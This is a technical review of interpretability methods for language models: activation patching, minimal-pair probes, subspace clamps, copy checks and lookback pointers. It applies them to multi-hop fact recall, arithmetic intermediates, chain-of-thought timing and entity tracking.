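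A training experiment in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* also separates a vector that makes the model say a word from one that supports the next step. The experiment fine-tuned models on a changed fact, such as a person's new citizenship, while pulling the state at the end of a phrase like "the country of citizenship of" that person towards a target vector. The layer, the strength of the pull and the rest of the training were the same for every target vector. The models were tested on 213 questions that needed another step, such as naming the new country's head of state.

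The three models answered 62% to 71% correctly when the target was the original model's state on reading "Japan" in a neutral sentence. They answered 22% to 23% correctly when the target was the output direction for "Japan", which is less than the 30% after ordinary fine-tuning. So making the phrase's vector point towards saying "Japan" didn't help the model use the fact.

However, a state that is about to produce a word can also carry the fact. Another target came from a prompt that lists a name once and leads the model to repeat it, which the model does 99% to 100% of the time. Training towards this state gave 49% to 67% correct answers. The same vector can precede an output in one place and support a further step in another. This is a reason to test both the vector and the position where the experimenter inserts it.

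### When the word is present but the swap fails

In the antonym and translation tasks, J-lens swaps almost never worked, and swaps using unembedding rows worked at most 7% of the time. Patching the whole state succeeded in 80% and 88% of cases, so the vector at the word's position contained what the model needed, but the J-lens directions evidently didn't match it.

The J-lens readings support this explanation. At the position of a country's name, the J-lens ranked the country first or second from layer 1 onwards. At layer 4, it ranked the words in the other two tasks only about 200th at their own positions. The words with more dictionary senses tended to rank lower. This may be because the averaging in the J-lens weakens effects that depend on which sense the writer means.

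The swap worked for only one of 100 antonym pairs. Replacing "undue" with "rural" at strength 4 changed the answer from "due" to "urban", but only at layers 18 to 20. Before layer 18, the J-lens showed mostly formatting symbols at the word's position, and by layer 21 the word's information had already passed to later tokens. For "comfortable", the J-lens first ranked the word in its top five at layer 23, after its information had passed to later tokens.

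A failed J-lens swap is therefore weak evidence against the content reading unless the J-lens shows the word in the vector under edit.

### Why a late whole-state rescue can carry a finished answer

After the last layer, the word scores depend only on the vector at the last token, so replacing that whole vector with the donor's reproduces the donor's output exactly, whatever the recipient's question was. Replacing it a few layers earlier is not certain to do so, but the remaining layers may have little effect.

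Suppose the donor prompt is "the state containing Oakland is". Two layers before the end, its vector gives "California" a score of 20 and no other word more than 12. If the last two layers can raise a score by at most 3, patching in this vector will make the recipient output "California", even though the recipient's prompt calls for a capital. If the donor prompt had also called for the capital, the same patch would look like a perfect rescue.

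Agarwal's results show this change with depth. In one experiment, the recipient prompt is about the capital of France and the donor prompt is about the official language of Japan. Replacing the recipient's last-token vector with the donor's in the middle layers mostly produced "French", which answers the donor's question for the recipient's country. In late layers, the main output was "Japanese", much as in the translation experiment by Dumas and colleagues.

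Agarwal describes the late result as the donor's entity winning, but "Japanese" is the donor's own answer. If the recipient were computing with the donor's fact, it would answer "Tokyo", which the scoring does not count as a separate category. Late patches from unrelated prompts also produced the donor's answer, in 92% to 97% of trials at the most affected layer. The late success rates are therefore poor evidence that the last token's vector carries a fact.

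### A check for copied answers

Each prompt in Mazaheri's language task has its own table of symbols, which makes these outcomes distinguishable. Suppose the recipient's passage is in Japanese and its table assigns K to Japanese and V to Swedish, while the donor's passage is in Swedish and its table assigns R to Swedish. The model should answer V if the patch transfers the language, but favour R if it transfers the finished answer.

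The main runs replaced the vectors at the prompt's last twelve tokens with the donor's, one layer at a time, in the 64-layer Qwen3.6-27B. Scoring considered only the four symbols in the recipient's table. The patch had no clear effect up to layer 33. The rates below are for the next layers and come from one set of 150 pairs. The last two columns follow from the published accuracy and effect, because the four rates must add up to 100%.

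| Layer | Original answer | Predicted symbol | Each other wrong symbol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 36 | 81% | 14% | 3% |
| 39 | 55% | 39% | 3% |
| 42 | 53% | 40% | 3% |
| 45 | 45% | 33% | 11% |

At layers 36 to 42, nearly every answer that changed became the predicted symbol. From layer 48, the original answer fell to about 20% and each of the two other wrong symbols rose to a similar rate, which suggests that the patch was disrupting the task. Mazaheri therefore bases conclusions only on layers 36 to 42. The rate of other wrong answers is a better sign of damage than a low rate of original answers, since a perfect swap would also reduce the original answers to zero.

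Copying can still imitate computation when the two tables happen to agree. If the donor's table also assigned V to Swedish, V would be both the computed answer and the donor's own. Mazaheri found this in 8 of 60 pairs, about as many as expected by chance with nine possible symbols, and recalculated the rates without them. We can recover the counts from the percentages:

| Layer | Predicted symbol, all 60 pairs | Without the 8 pairs | In the 8 pairs |
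| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 39 | 26 (43%) | 23 of 52 (44%) | 3 |
| 48 | 29 (48%) | 25 of 52 (48%) | 4 |
| 57 | 22 (37%) | 15 of 52 (29%) | 7 |

At layers 39 and 48, the patch worked about equally well whether or not the donor's own answer matched the prediction. At layer 57, it produced the predicted symbol in seven of the eight matching pairs but in only 29% of the others, close to the 25% expected from guessing. If the 22 successes were spread at random across all the pairs, at least seven would fall in those eight about three times in 1,000. The patch at layer 57 probably transferred the donor's final answer symbol. This check is impossible in an experiment where donor and recipient have the same question, because the donor's answer then matches the prediction in every pair.

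In the 62-layer Gemma-4-31B, the predicted symbol led the average of the other wrong symbols by 11 to 17 percentage points at layer 37 and by 55 to 65 points at layer 40. The original answer fell from about 75% to 9–15%. Mazaheri interprets the jump as wholesale copying of the donor's late computation, but copying alone can't produce a lead of 55 points, because a copied symbol would match the prediction in only about one pair in nine. It seems more likely that the patch at layer 40 transferred the language in most pairs and the model then used the recipient's table. Repeating the check for matching symbols at that layer would help settle this.

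### Choosing the position and the layer

Mazaheri's results also show that edits near the end of the prompt can change a fact. In that task, the model first gathers the language at the last few tokens and then looks up its symbol. When Gemma answers the Dallas question, it uses the state at the city's position. In both cases, the edit should be made at the position from which the next step reads the fact, after the fact has formed and before that step has finished reading it.

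Other studies fit this rule. In the small trained model of *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, the bridge entity forms at the position of the first relation, and the second step begins at a later position. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* replaced only a fitted entity component at the position where the model currently held the bridge entity. Donors with a different entity redirected the later entities and the final answer. Donors that had reached the same entity by another route left the answer unchanged in over 99.5% of cases, so the edit changed the entity without disturbing much else.

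The effect of an edit can also fade if the edit is made at too early a layer. When Mazaheri patched the last token at layer 33, the donor's language had disappeared from the lens readings by layers 46 to 51. About half of the effect survived when the patch was at layer 36, and nearly all of it survived from layer 39 onward. Mazaheri favors the explanation that later layers attend to the passage again and restore the recipient's own language, but no experiment tested this by hiding the passage. The number of patched positions also matters. Patching twelve tokens gave the predicted symbol a lead of 34 points, while patching only the last token gave a lead of 2.5 points, which could be due to chance.

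A lens reading is not enough to choose the position. At layer 39, Mazaheri patched the whole vector, the output of the attention layer and the output of one part of that attention layer. All three patches moved the lens reading towards the donor's language by nearly the same amount, but their effects on the preference for the predicted symbol differed by a factor of more than seven.

For the Dallas question, an experimenter could proceed as follows:

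1. Run whole-state patches at each candidate position and layer, with "the state containing Oakland is" as the donor.
2. Keep the positions and layers at which the output is "Sacramento" and not "California".
3. Run the subspace edit there, and drop any pairs in which the donor's own answer equals the computed one.

Putting the city before the question also makes it less likely that the donor vector already contains the answer. In "the capital of the state containing Oakland is", the word "capital" comes before the city, so the model may already have worked out "Sacramento" at "Oakland". In "Oakland is in a state whose capital is", the question comes after the city, so the vector at "Oakland" can't depend on it, though it could still contain the capital as a well-known fact about the state.

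The evidence for particular layers is narrow. *MicroLens* tested one model with one prompt format per task, used only single-token words, and drew its 40 US pairs from 25 questions. A pilot on the smaller Gemma-3-1B gave the same split between pushes and swaps for capitals. Agarwal tested models of at most 8 billion parameters on one-step questions. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* found that inserting the bridge entity at a single layer of Qwen2.5-7B worked best at layers 2 to 10 of 28, although later positions read it until about layer 24. The best layer for an edit may therefore come well before the last layer at which the model reads the fact.

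Larger models may also use a different position. *Bridge Routing Heads* (Kim, Choe and colleagues, 2026) studied two-step questions in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. It looked for attention heads, the units that move information between positions, that mattered more when the model had to infer the bridge entity than when the question named it. Removing the heads shared across all five tested languages raised the loss on the correct answer 39 to 89 times as much as removing random heads.

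Kim and colleagues conclude that these heads carry the bridge entity into the final answer. If the entity arrives at the last token before the second step, swapping it there might change the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", which it did not do in Gemma. They also inserted hidden states from the layers of some of these heads into another prompt, and the model generated the bridge entity's name. This shows that the states contain the entity, but a swap at the last token is needed to show whether these models compute the answer from it there.

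## Telling a computed value from copied digits in arithmetic

Suppose a prompt says that a = 1 + b and b = 3 + 2, and asks for a. The answer is 6, and the sub-answer b = 5 has the role that Texas has in the Dallas question. Detecting 5 in the model's internal state doesn't show that the model has added 3 and 2, because a state with separate copies of the 3 and the 2 also contains enough information to predict 5. A rescue is just as ambiguous. If the donor prompt has b = 4 + 2, inserting its component should change the answer to 7 whether the component carries the sum or only a copy of the 4.

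The Dallas question has the same problem, because the name "Dallas" determines the state. Arithmetic makes the problem easier to study, because an experimenter can combine almost any digit with any other. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, the independent researcher Aur Shalev Merin developed tests that distinguish a computed value from copies of the inputs, and tried each one in settings where the right result was clear in advance.

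### A copied digit that an ordinary probe misses

Many studies of hidden reasoning use a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a value from a model's internal state. They often apply it at the last token of the prompt, where the answer begins. They conclude that the model has computed the value if the probe succeeds, and that it hasn't if the probe fails.

Shalev Merin checked this reasoning on a digit that appears in the question and so needs no computation. The check used minimal pairs, which are prompts that differ in a single token. Each of 77 maths word problems had ten versions that differed only in the last digit of one number, so any difference between their states at the last token must come from that digit.

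An ordinary probe sees one prompt at a time. The minimal-pair probe sees each state after subtracting the average of the ten versions. Both had to identify the digit in kinds of problem that were absent from their training, and guessing would be right 10% of the time:

| Model | Minimal-pair probe | Ordinary probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ouro-1.4B | 92–97% | 15–23% |
| Ouro-2.6B | 79% on average | 14–17% |
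| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 88% on average | 12–14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85% on average | 13–27% |

More training data helped the ordinary probe only partly. With 45,249 training questions, its best result was 52%, in the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, and it stayed below 30% in that model's other layers.

A digit can be present in the state and still be hard to detect. Suppose that, for a question about stickers, one number in the state is 50 when a digit is 3 and 51 when it is 7, and that for a question about trains the same number is 20 and 21. No single cut-off separates the 3s from the 7s. Subtracting each question's own average gives −0.5 for a 3 and +0.5 for a 7 in both questions. In Ouro-1.4B, the spread among the ten versions of a question was 5% to 7% of the spread between questions.

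A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a value is absent, and a successful one is weak evidence that the model computed anything. Shalev Merin added an irrelevant sentence about a park with "43 red benches" to the problems. On minimal pairs, a probe at the last token of Ouro-1.4B identified the irrelevant digit at least 96% of the time and the colour at least 99%. Changing the irrelevant number almost never changed the start of the answer, so the probe wasn't just detecting a different answer. If even irrelevant words are copied to the last token, a probe for a + b may be relying on copies of a and b.

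The minimal-pair probe needs all ten versions of a question, so it can show that a digit is present but can't decode a new prompt.

### Copies, mixtures and sums

Shalev Merin trained the same probe on a plain list of the input digits instead of the model's state, to measure how accurate it could be using copied digits alone. That accuracy is the copy ceiling. If the probe is more accurate on the state, the state must contain something that combines the digits.

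Let a and b each be 0, 1 or 2, and add them modulo 3. The pairs that sum to 0 are (0, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 1), so each value of a and each value of b occurs once. The same is true of the pairs that sum to 1 and of those that sum to 2. If the state holds only separate copies of the two digits, its average is the same for all three sums, so the probe does no better than chance.

Exceeding the copy ceiling doesn't prove that the model added the numbers. Suppose the state also contains the product a × b, for some unrelated reason. The average product is 4/3 when the sum is 0 or 1, and 1/3 when the sum is 2, so the state carries some information about the sum. But it carries just as much about the difference, because the average product is 5/3 when a − b is 0, and 2/3 otherwise.

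The operation swap is meant to catch such mixtures by comparing problems that need a + b with otherwise identical problems that need a − b. A model that computes the intermediate value should represent the sum more strongly in the plus problems and the difference more strongly in the minus problems. A mixture that forms regardless of the operation won't change this way.

The first version of the swap compared probe accuracies, and it failed when Shalev Merin tried it on a known case. It didn't detect b one token before Qwen2.5-7B wrote b, where the model must already have represented it. At that position, the probe could identify the sum, the difference and even random functions of the two digits 99% to 100% of the time, so there was almost no difference in accuracy to measure.

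The replacement compares shares of variance. It first removes whatever copies of the digits explain, and then asks how much of the remaining variation between states comes from differences between the averages for each sum, or for each difference. In the modulo 3 example, the shares are:

| Besides the copies, the state contains | Share for the sum | Share for the difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
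| The product a × b | 50% | 50% |
| The sum | 100% | 0% |
| The sum, plus a faint random code for each pair | 95% | 5% |

In the last row, the sum accounts for 90% of the remaining variance and the random codes for 10%, which on average splits evenly between the sum's and the difference's shares. The two shares therefore differ by 90 points. Because every pair has its own code, a good enough probe can still identify both the sum and the difference perfectly, so its accuracy is the same for both.

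The test combines the shares from the two kinds of problem:

D₊ = share for the sum − share for the difference, in plus problems

D₋ = share for the difference − share for the sum, in minus problems

I = (D₊ + D₋) / 2

If a model always favours differences, D₋ rises by as much as D₊ falls, and the preference cancels out of I. The test is positive only if D₊ and D₋ are both above zero, I is reliably above zero, and I is at least 0.30 times N, the average share of the value that the problem needs. Shalev Merin based the 0.30 threshold on 420 simulated states that contained mixtures but no computed value, in which I/N never exceeded 0.19.

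On new problems, just before the model wrote the value, the ratio was 0.65 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.48 in Mistral-7B. None of 420 fresh simulations passed. But in small transformers, the test was also positive at positions where the value was present but nothing used it. A positive result is therefore evidence that a model holds a computed value, but showing that the model uses it requires a separate test.

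### A clamp without the copied digit

A clamp tests whether the model uses the computed value. It repeats the usual subspace edit after several layers of the same run, so that later layers can't easily restore the original. The subspace again comes from average states, here one for each value of b. These averages also contain copies of the digits, because the sum limits which digits are possible. A sum of 2, for example, requires both digits to be 2 or less. Shalev Merin therefore used a copy projection to remove the copied digits' directions before the edit.

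A value counted as used if the clamp produced the predicted output at least 10 percentage points more often than the same edit did in a random subspace. It counted as unused if the confidence interval for that gain stayed below 2 points. Results between these limits counted as unclear.

One token before Qwen2.5-7B wrote b, the clamp made it write the donor's b in 61% of pairs. These successes are close to guaranteed, since b was the next token in any case. A harder check needs a value that the model uses but never writes, and for this Shalev Merin returned to capitals. The prompt was "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is", with 1,038 cities in 25 countries. The table shows how often each edit changed the answer to the capital of the donor's country:

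| Component replaced | At the city's name | At the last token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Country, with the city's name projected out | 79% | 0% |
| City's name | 0% | 0% |
| Random subspace | 0% | 0% |
| Whole state | 85% | 0% |

From layer 12 onwards, a simple readout at the last token identified the country 92% to 100% of the time, but the model didn't use the information at that token. Similarly, Gemma uses the state at "Dallas" and not at "is".

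The clamp had no effect at the last token, but this is a limited success because replacing the whole state had no effect there either. The result mainly rules out one kind of false positive, in which an edit works by activating directions that are normally dormant in the model. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes this problem.

The 79% result shows that the clamp can detect an unwritten value, and the city's name can't explain that result. The copy projection kept 99% of the country's subspace, and the clamp still worked in 52% of cases when the donor prompt named a person born in the other country. But the component might carry the capital instead of the country, because the request for the capital comes before the city's name in the prompt, and the copy projection removed only the city's name.

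A test on five small transformers avoids this gap. The models had to compute s = x + z or x − z modulo 23, look s up in a fixed scrambled table, and add a number w to the result. The clamp acted on a semicolon straight after x and z. The vector there can't contain the answer, because w comes later in the prompt. Even with six filler tokens between the semicolon and w, the clamp produced the predicted answer 60 to 97 points more often than the random edit in all five models. It had no such effect in five control models, which Shalev Merin trained on a similar task that doesn't require s.

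### An intermediate value in a looped model

The looped transformer Ouro-1.4B runs its layers four times, and one hope for such models is that the extra loops work as a hidden chain of thought. Shalev Merin looked for an unwritten intermediate value in word problems such as: "Maya has 30 stickers, a friend gives her 30 more, and she uses 13. How many does she have left?" If the three numbers are a, b and c, the answer is a + b − c, or 47. The tests were done at the tens digit, 4, from which the model predicts the units digit, 7.

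For the operation swap, the problems came in two versions. In one, someone "gave" the person b more stickers, and in the other, someone "took" b of them. After removing the copies and the answer, the shares of the remaining variance were:

| Problems | Share for a + b | Share for a − b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Gave", which needs a + b | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| "Took", which needs a − b | 0.1% | 0.8% |

D₊ is 0.2 points and D₋ is 0.7 points, so their mean, I, is 0.45 points. N is 0.7%, so I/N is about 0.64 (0.63 from the unrounded values), well above the threshold of 0.30. The result held after Shalev Merin accounted for carrying and borrowing, which affect the tens digit, but the sum's lead in the "gave" problems fell to 0.1 points.

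A small part of the state therefore varies with the operation, but that part may not be an intermediate step. In Maya's problem, the units digit of a + b is 0, which can also be recovered by adding the units digits of the answer and c, since 7 + 3 = 10. If a model found the answer by some other route and kept it together with c, no probe could distinguish its state from this one.

It is hard to test whether Ouro uses a representation because the model undoes single edits. Wang and Reid attribute this to Ouro's training, which makes the state at the end of every loop readable by the output matrix. Each loop converts its results into that form, and the next loop must recompute its own internal version. When Shalev Merin replaced the answer's own component after the first loop alone, the donor's digit appeared in only 0.9% of pairs.

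Clamping after each of the first three loops solved this problem. The donor's digit appeared in 91% of pairs with the answer's component, about 4% with the component for a + b, and 0.3% with a random subspace. Under the rule set in advance, a + b counts as "not used" because the component for a − b worked slightly more often. But that comparison was a poor one, since in the small transformers the subspace for the wrong operation often changed the answer about as much as the right one, even though the models did use the value. The result is unclear when compared with the random subspace. These clamps also left the copied digits in place, so some of the 4% could come from them.

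If Ouro keeps a running total, another natural place for it is the end of the sentence that gives b, before c appears. Replacing the whole state at every token between b and the end of that sentence changed the answer in 0.1% of pairs, while replacing the state at b itself changed it in 91%. So the model takes b from the number's own token, and the answer doesn't seem to depend on any running total formed at the end of the sentence.

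### Kudo and colleagues' case about written reasoning

The same tests are relevant to whether language models settle their answers before or after they begin to write out their reasoning, a question Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) asked in *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*. In the 2026 version, *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, they conclude that models compute sub-answers and answers while writing and haven't derived an answer when they finish reading the question. The written chain of thought can therefore count as a faithful reflection of the internal computation.

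Kudo and colleagues trained a probe for each position and layer in nine models. Before the chain of thought, the probes identified the sub-answer at most 50.5% of the time and the final answer 17.9%. Within the chain, they were 95% to 100% accurate. The researchers counted a value as computed only if a probe reached 90%, to avoid treating a middling result as evidence of an early sub-answer. They also found that patching the internal states of the question had little effect on the chain.

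The gap between 50.5% and 95% or more is large, and the patching doesn't depend on probes. The weak point is treating a low probe score as evidence that a value is absent. When Shalev Merin repeated the method with Qwen2.5-7B, the probe identified one of the two copied digits only 59% of the time at the last token of the question. Minimal pairs identified it every time, so the 90% rule would have wrongly classified the digit as absent.

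The re-test used problems of the form a = k ± b and b = d₁ ± d₂, like the example with k = 1, d₁ = 3 and d₂ = 2. Before the chain, the ordinary probe identified b 64% of the time. The state also combined the two digits more than copies could explain. The operation swap gave an unclear result, however, because the difference d₁ − d₂ had the larger share in both plus and minus problems. This isn't evidence that the model lacks b, since the same pattern appeared three tokens before the model wrote b.

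In Kudo and colleagues' format, the chain repeats the equation for b before solving it. Shalev Merin replaced the whole state from layer 12 on, either at the end of b's equation in the question or at the question's last token. In a small check with 40 pairs, neither edit ever changed the value the model wrote for b. The model evidently computes b from the chain's copy of the equation, as Kudo and colleagues would predict.

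A shorter format leaves out the repeated equation, so the model has to write "b = 5, a = 6" straight from the question. The edits below were all at the last digit of b's equation, which is d₂ itself:

| Component replaced | Model writes the donor's b |
| --- | --- |
| Whole state | 96% |
| Copied digit | 96% |
| b, with the copy left in | 30% |
| b, with the copy projected out | 2% |

Nearly all of the 30% effect came from the copied digit. The effect fell to 2% under the projection, which kept 75% to 85% of b's directions, so the loss of directions is unlikely to explain the fall. An experimenter who stopped at 30% would probably report that the model had worked out b before writing anything.

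### Why a null result can mean little

The question matters more when the model answers without a chain of thought, because it must combine the numbers without writing b. Qwen2.5-7B got 69% of these problems right. Kudo and colleagues report 77.8% accuracy in their version, where the probe identified the sub-answer before the model answered 69.1% of the time.

Because k was the same throughout each set of problems, b and the answer always changed together, so an effect attributed to b could come from the answer as well as from the copied digits. Shalev Merin therefore projected out both the copies and the answer. Before this projection, clamping b's directions changed the answer to the donor's in 28% of pairs at the end of b's equation and in 35% just before the answer. Afterwards, the rates were 1% and 3%.

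The 1% and 3% are only weak evidence that Qwen doesn't use b on its own, because the projection had left just 35% to 54% of b's directions. Shalev Merin applied similar projections to the small transformers that certainly used their intermediate value. When the projection kept 55% to 67% of the value's directions, the clamp detected the value in all five models. When it kept 26% to 44%, the clamp detected the value in only three. In one of the other two, the result counted as "not used", although the clamp without the projection changed the answer in 97% of pairs.

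### Pairs with the same answer

A better choice is a pair of prompts with the same answer, which makes it unnecessary to project the answer out. For example, the recipient could be a = 1 + b, b = 3 + 2, and the donor a = 0 + b, b = 4 + 2. Both answers are 6, so, as with the yes-or-no question about Mexico, the answer can't contribute to the difference between the prompts. If the patch carries the donor's b = 6 into the recipient, the model should compute 1 + 6 = 7. Neither prompt has this answer, so the model can't have copied it.

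Shalev Merin first used such pairs to test a clamp at d₂, the last digit of b's equation. Projecting out only the copies left 85% of b's directions. The clamp gave the predicted answer in 4% of pairs, while replacing the copied digit gave it in 88%. The copied digit predicts the same answer as b does, since the model can add the digits again. The model therefore seems to take mostly the digit from this token.

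The remaining experiments did not use subspaces. After b's equation, the prompt continues with five tokens: a semicolon, the letter in the question, a question mark, the letter "a" and an equals sign. A space follows, from which the model predicts the answer. If the model works out b at its equation and passes the value through any of the five tokens, replacing the states of all five should transfer it. Shalev Merin replaced their whole states after every layer at once, which the paper calls a relay patch.

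In equal-answer pairs, the relay patch produced the predicted answer in 0.3% of 1,000 pairs that differed in d₁ and 0.2% of 1,000 pairs that differed in d₂. Replacing the state at the differing digit produced that answer in 90% and 88% of pairs, respectively. The same kind of edit works where the information is present, and no projection could have weakened the edit. The five tokens therefore do not pass on b by itself.

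### Why pairs with different answers are also needed

Equal-answer pairs can't detect a finished answer. If the equals sign already holds 6, the relay patch replaces one 6 with another and nothing changes. The same happens if it holds b together with k, because the donor's b = 6 and k = 0 also lead to 6. Shalev Merin therefore repeated the test with pairs that share k but have different answers. The recipient in both columns below is a = 1 + b, b = 3 + 2:

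| What the five tokens carry | Donor a = 0 + b, b = 4 + 2 | Donor a = 1 + b, b = 4 + 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| b alone | 7 | 7 |
| b together with k | 6 | 7 |
| The finished answer | 6 | 7 |
| Nothing the model uses | 6 | 6 |

In pairs with different answers, the relay patch gave the donor's answer 8.1% and 8.3% of the time, while patching the differing digit's own token gave it more than 99% of the time. The confidence intervals for the relay patch run from about 6% to 11%, so the effect is real but falls in the unclear range. If the five tokens carried b alone, both designs should have shown it. The tokens carry either something that already includes k, such as the finished answer, or copies of the digits held together with k.

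After seeing this result, Shalev Merin designed a follow-up that replaced the equals sign and the other four tokens separately. Replacing the equals sign alone produced the donor's answer in 5% to 6% of pairs, and replacing the other four together produced it in 1% to 2%. The equals sign is part of the line the model is completing. If that line counts as output, the result agrees with Kudo and colleagues. If it counts as part of the question, the model may have begun to form an answer slightly before writing it.

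The model could also have stored b at the last digit of its equation and read it from there without going through the five tokens. To check this, Shalev Merin used pairs of prompts with the same d₂ but different d₁, so the copied digit at that position was the same in both. Replacing the whole state at that position gave the predicted answer in 6% of the equal-answer pairs and 7% of the different-answer pairs. So b may be available at its equation in a few cases, but the answer mostly doesn't depend on it there.

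Single-layer patches suggest that the model combines the numbers late. In equal-answer pairs, replacing d₁ after layer 22 of 28 gave the predicted answer 70% of the time, but replacing it after layer 23 did so only 2% of the time. In different-answer pairs, patching the state just before the answer gave the donor's answer in 76% to 95% of cases after layer 23. By contrast, in the capital question, the same model already used the state at the city's name to find the capital at layer 4.

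Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (*All for One*, 2025) found a similar late step in Llama-3-8B on sums of three numbers, A + B + C. For the first 15 of 32 layers, they replaced the vector at each token with its average over many prompts containing that token in the same place, so the vector at B held no information about A. They let the last token read the others in only the next two layers, and never let the other tokens read each other. The restricted model correctly answered 99.5% of the sums that the full model got right, so Llama can add three numbers without storing A + B at B. The full model might still store A + B there, although cutting the last token's access to the numbers in one of those two layers lowered accuracy on every task.

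However, the match with the relay experiment is only partial. The restricted model failed almost completely on word problems and on short Python programs that assign numbers to variables and then combine them. Kudo and colleagues' problems look more like those programs than like a bare sum. A late reading of the digits would also be consistent with the model looking up the answer in a memorised table for each combination of k, d₁ and d₂, without computing b as a separate step. Shalev Merin does not rule this out, and tested only one of the nine models and one type of problem.

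## When the subspace says where to copy from

A restored component may mark the position of the item that the model should read next, or it may control whether the model copies from the prompt at all. Either could bring back a lost answer without encoding the fact or the answer word.

Suppose a component at "is" in the Dallas question makes later layers read from the city's position. Erasing it would destroy "Austin", and restoring it would bring the answer back. Restoring it from a donor prompt about Oakland would also bring back "Austin", because the recipient still has "Dallas" at that position. An Oakland donor therefore exposes a position signal in this question.

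When the prompt lists the possible answers, transplanting a component from donor to recipient doesn't show whether it encodes content or a place to copy from. If both prompts begin "Texas: Austin. California: Sacramento", a component that encodes "second entry" changes the recipient's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", and so would one that encodes the content.

### How an attention head fetches a word by position

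Take the prompt "The pear is in box A, the apple is in box B, the clock is in box C. Which box holds the apple?" To answer, the model has to copy "B" to the last token. An attention head at the last token computes a query vector from the state there, and a key and a value from the state r at each token it can read:

query q = W_Q r_last, key k = W_K r, value v = W_V r

weight on a token ∝ exp(q · k / √n)

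Here n is the length of the key vectors. The head sums the values using these weights, multiplies the result by one more matrix, and adds it to the residual stream at the last token. The query and keys determine where the head reads, and the values determine what it copies.

The model can use order to find the right box:

1. While reading the list, it adds an order signal ("first", "second" or "third") to each object and each box letter.
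2. At "apple" in the question, a head finds the earlier "apple" and copies its signal, "second".
3. Another head copies "second" to the last token.
4. There, "second" produces a query that matches the key at "B", and a head copies the letter.

Suppose, for example, that the keys at A, B and C are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the query, already divided by √n, is (0, 5, 0). The scores are 0, 5 and 0, so B gets 98.7% of the weight. Replacing the query with its average over the three positions gives each letter a third of the weight, and the answer is lost. Restoring (0, 5, 0) brings back "B", and inserting (5, 0, 0) from a donor whose question is about its first object produces "A". None of the inserted vectors contains a letter.

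Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) call this pattern a lookback in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. The order signal at the last token is the pointer, the matching signal at "B" is the address, and the letter is the payload. They build on Feng and Steinhardt (2023), who found that models tag entities that belong together with shared "binding IDs", and Dai and colleagues (2024), who found tags that record order.

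A token can hold an address that helps the model retrieve an answer, even if the answer can't be decoded at that token. In "the apple is in box B", the vector at "apple" can't contain "B" because "B" comes later, but it can hold the address that the model later associates with "B". *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) therefore argues that failing to decode a value at a token doesn't rule out that the token helps retrieve it.

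### Patching the pointer and the payload separately

Prakash and colleagues used short stories about what characters believe. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The donor story reverses the order of the characters and containers and changes the drinks, so Carla's cup comes first and contains tea. The researchers replaced the vector at the colon that ends the prompt, one layer at a time, in 80 pairs of stories.

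In Llama-3-70B, the patch changed the answer to "beer" at layers 34 to 52. Neither original run gave this answer, but beer is the first drink in the recipient's story, and the donor's question was about the first drink in the donor's story. After layer 56, the output was "tea" in all 80 pairs. The model therefore seems to represent the answer's position first and retrieve the word between layers 52 and 56.

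However, each story contains only two drinks, so a component that encoded "the other drink" instead of "the first drink" would also produce "beer". Ruling this out requires longer lists of drinks.

Another experiment by Prakash and colleagues shows that editing the source of a position signal can have no effect even though the model uses the signal. The model copies the order signals of the characters and containers to the drinks, where they serve as addresses, and to the end of the prompt, where they serve as pointers. When the researchers patched the names of the characters and containers, the pointer and the address changed together, so they still matched and the answer stayed the same. The answer changed only when they also froze the vectors at the drinks.

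### One pair of prompts, two sets of labels

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, compared position with word identity in prompts about seven boxes. Each prompt lists what the boxes contain, puts two more objects into boxes, and ends with "Box 1 contains the". In shortened form, one pair is:

- recipient: the apple is in Box 1 and the jade in Box 2; put the map in Box 3 and the photo in Box 1;
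- donor: the cake is in Box 3 and the orange in Box 1; put the pear in Box 1 and the pin in Box 3.

The right answers are the apple and the photo for the recipient, and the orange and the pear for the donor. In the donor, the orange is second in the list and the pear is the first object added. Patching the last token's vector could then have these results:

| The vector carries | Objects favoured in the recipient |
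| --- | --- |
| Positions | jade, map |
| Object words | orange, pear |
| The box number only | apple, photo |

The same prompts can isolate either signal, depending on which objects the experimenter labels as correct. Tang and colleagues trained a mask that selects a few of the main directions of variation in the last token's state. Training favours directions that carry position when the labels are jade and map, and directions that carry the object words when the labels are orange and pear.

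In CodeLlama-13B, the model used the position directions at around layers 15 to 25 and the object-word directions at around layers 30 to 40. The position result also held in Gemma-2-2B. Patching only the selected position directions worked nearly as well as patching the whole state, so the training didn't create the effect. A mask trained on objects from the initial list also worked for objects added later, and vice versa.

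CodeLlama's first word was a correct object in 91% of similar prompts with one added object, but it named exactly the right objects in only about 19%. The patching experiments used prompts with a correct first word, so they show how the model fetches one object, not how it tracks everything in a box.

### When the donor's own answer is not a copied answer

In Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, the prompts separate position from two other signals. The recipient reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and asks what Tim loves. The donor reads "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea" and asks what Ann loves. The patch again replaces the last token's vector:

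| The vector carries | Output in the recipient |
| --- | --- |
| The position, second | jam |
| The name in the question, Ann | ale |
| A pointer to the word "pie", or the word itself | pie |
| Nothing the model uses | tea |

The name signal is the closest to the content reading, because the model has to look up the recipient's own entry for Ann. The four-bin scoring would count an output of "pie" as evidence for the answer-token reading, because "pie" is the donor's answer. But a pointer could also produce that output by making the model find "pie" in the recipient's prompt and copy it.

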